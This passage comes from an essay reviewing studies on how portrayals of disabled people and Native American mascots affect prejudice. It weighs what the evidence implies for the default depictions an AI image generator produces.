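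Effects can also change over time. *Prejudicial reactions to the removal of Native American mascots* (Jimenez et al., 2021) used implicit bias test results from 358,644 people. Prejudice against Native Americans rose in the year after teams dropped Chief Wahoo and the University of Illinois's Chief Illiniwek, but the Illiniwek effect had diminished after six years. Jimenez says in the University of Washington's *Bias against Native Americans spikes when mascots are removed* (2021) that the rise is no reason to keep mascots. A developer who changed a familiar default depiction might face a similar backlash, and researchers who stopped measuring after a year could mistake it for the lasting effect.

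### Inspiring, pitying and everyday portrayals

The Behavioural Insights Team ran a much larger experiment with the British disability charity Scope. It randomly assigned 5,498 members of the public to see one of seven messages about disabled people or no message. The message that improved attitudes most asked readers to imagine a disabled person's experience of unfair treatment. It was also one of only two that made people more likely to click for information on supporting equality.

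The second most effective message described a disabled athlete as "superhuman". The researchers had expected it to do worse, and still advise campaigners to avoid the word because disability activists dislike it. They think the message was probably effective because of the athlete's personal story and high status. That is plausible, since the most effective message was about an unexceptional person, but they didn't test the athlete's story without the word.

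A message about everyday activities that disabled and non-disabled people share did less to improve attitudes than either of these, although it is the closest to what disabled people in Mack's focus groups wanted from pictures. The results do support those who object to pity, because people who read about an injustice suffered by a low-status disabled person were less inclined to say that disabled people can take care of themselves.

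There is less evidence about pictures. In *The role of media in reducing and reinforcing stigma*, Teagle, Thornton and colleagues (2026) showed 103 adults, with an average age of 22, ten images each of people with visible differences such as scars. One group saw smiling people with positive captions, another saw film villains such as the Joker with captions about their crimes, and a third saw neutral photographs. Self-reported stigma rose among those who saw the villains and didn't change in the other groups. The rise is hard to interpret because participants might have reacted to the crimes in the captions rather than the scars. More than three-quarters of participants already followed somebody with a visible difference on social media, so their stigma may have been too low to begin with for the positive pictures to reduce it much.

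Participants in all three groups also felt better about their own bodies afterwards. Teagle and colleagues suggest that they may have been comparing themselves favourably with the people in the pictures. If so, this would be a fairly literal case of Young's complaint that such images use one group for another's benefit. But every participant saw pictures, so the scores could have risen just because people answered the questions twice.

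Film may do more. *Disabling prejudice* compared a documentary about a Paralympic sprinter with one about an athlete recovering from a non-disabling injury, and found evidence that the sprinter's story could change attitudes to disabled people through viewers' emotions. *Beyond Visibility* (Cossu, Estes and Vosgerau, 2026) found in nine preregistered studies that advertisements featuring disabled people improved consumers' attitudes to the advertisement, brand and product. That gives companies a reason to include disabled people, but someone can like an advertisement without becoming less prejudiced.

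### How far the results reach

None of these experiments compared the pictures an image generator might produce for "a photo of a disabled person". The experiments on names used only words, and Teagle's combined pictures with captions. Most tested the effect of a few minutes' exposure, often on students, whereas any effect of AI-generated pictures would probably come from seeing many of them over years.

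Most also relied on what people said about themselves. In Schumann and Zohny's experiment, participants reported fewer negative feelings about physically disabled people than about "most people". This is hard to reconcile with the bullying disabled people faced in VRChat, and suggests that some participants gave the answer they thought they should.

The dispute over visibility also needs evidence about the effects of leaving a group out of pictures. *Oh, the places you'll go* (2024), on Native American children, notes that there is less direct evidence about omission than about misrepresentation.

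A more useful experiment would show people many pictures over several months. Researchers could randomly assign each person to see wheelchairs in 100%, 60% or 20% of the pictures of disabled people, and later observe how participants treated disabled job applicants. The experiment should include disabled participants too, because a picture might reassure non-disabled viewers but discourage disabled ones.

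Even with evidence about viewers, somebody would have to choose which effects count. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, a message consisting of facts increased non-disabled people's support for equality but lowered their opinion of disabled people's competence. More data could allow precise estimates of both effects without showing which is more important.

### If a disliked picture reduces prejudice

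Suppose a later experiment found that the athlete's story did work better with the word "superhuman", and most disabled people still disliked it. The developer of an image generator would still have to decide whether it should draw disabled people in the same heroic style.

The best argument for doing so is that prejudice harms disabled people far more than a picture they dislike. Prejudice can deprive them of a job and its income, whereas they can look away from a poster. Schumann and Zohny make a similar argument about people who have committed violent crimes: reducing stigma may help them reintegrate and reoffend less, which benefits everybody. Some of the dislike may also rest on a mistaken worry that the athlete message would make people overlook the barriers disabled people face. The Behavioural Insights Team found no sign of this, so anyone who disliked the message only for that reason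 should reconsider.

The best argument against letting evidence about viewers settle the matter is that disabled people are entitled to refuse help on these terms, just as a competent adult is entitled to refuse an operation that would do them good. Disabled people may also reasonably think that they shouldn't have to look heroic to be treated decently, and that changing prejudiced people's minds isn't their job. The comparison with surgery is imperfect, because a patient refuses only for themselves, while a majority that rejects a picture also refuses on behalf of members who would gladly accept it in return for less discrimination.

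On present evidence, members' dislike of a picture should usually count for more than its benefits. Developers can establish the dislike by asking people, whereas the benefits are uncertain and may not last. A large, lasting fall in discrimination would be a good reason to accept a picture that members found mildly irritating, but a weaker reason if they found it degrading. Developers should also look for an effective picture that members accept, since the most effective message in the experiment wasn't the one activists disliked.

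The mascot research raises the opposite problem, in which a picture that many members like harms some of them. City Journal cites polls in which nine in ten Native Americans took no offence at team names, but a name that most people don't find offensive could still affect a teenager's self-esteem. Adults have a weaker claim to accept that risk for other people's children than for themselves. If researchers found that a popular picture of disabled people did lasting harm of this kind, a developer would have good reason not to make it the default, but could still provide it to those who asked.
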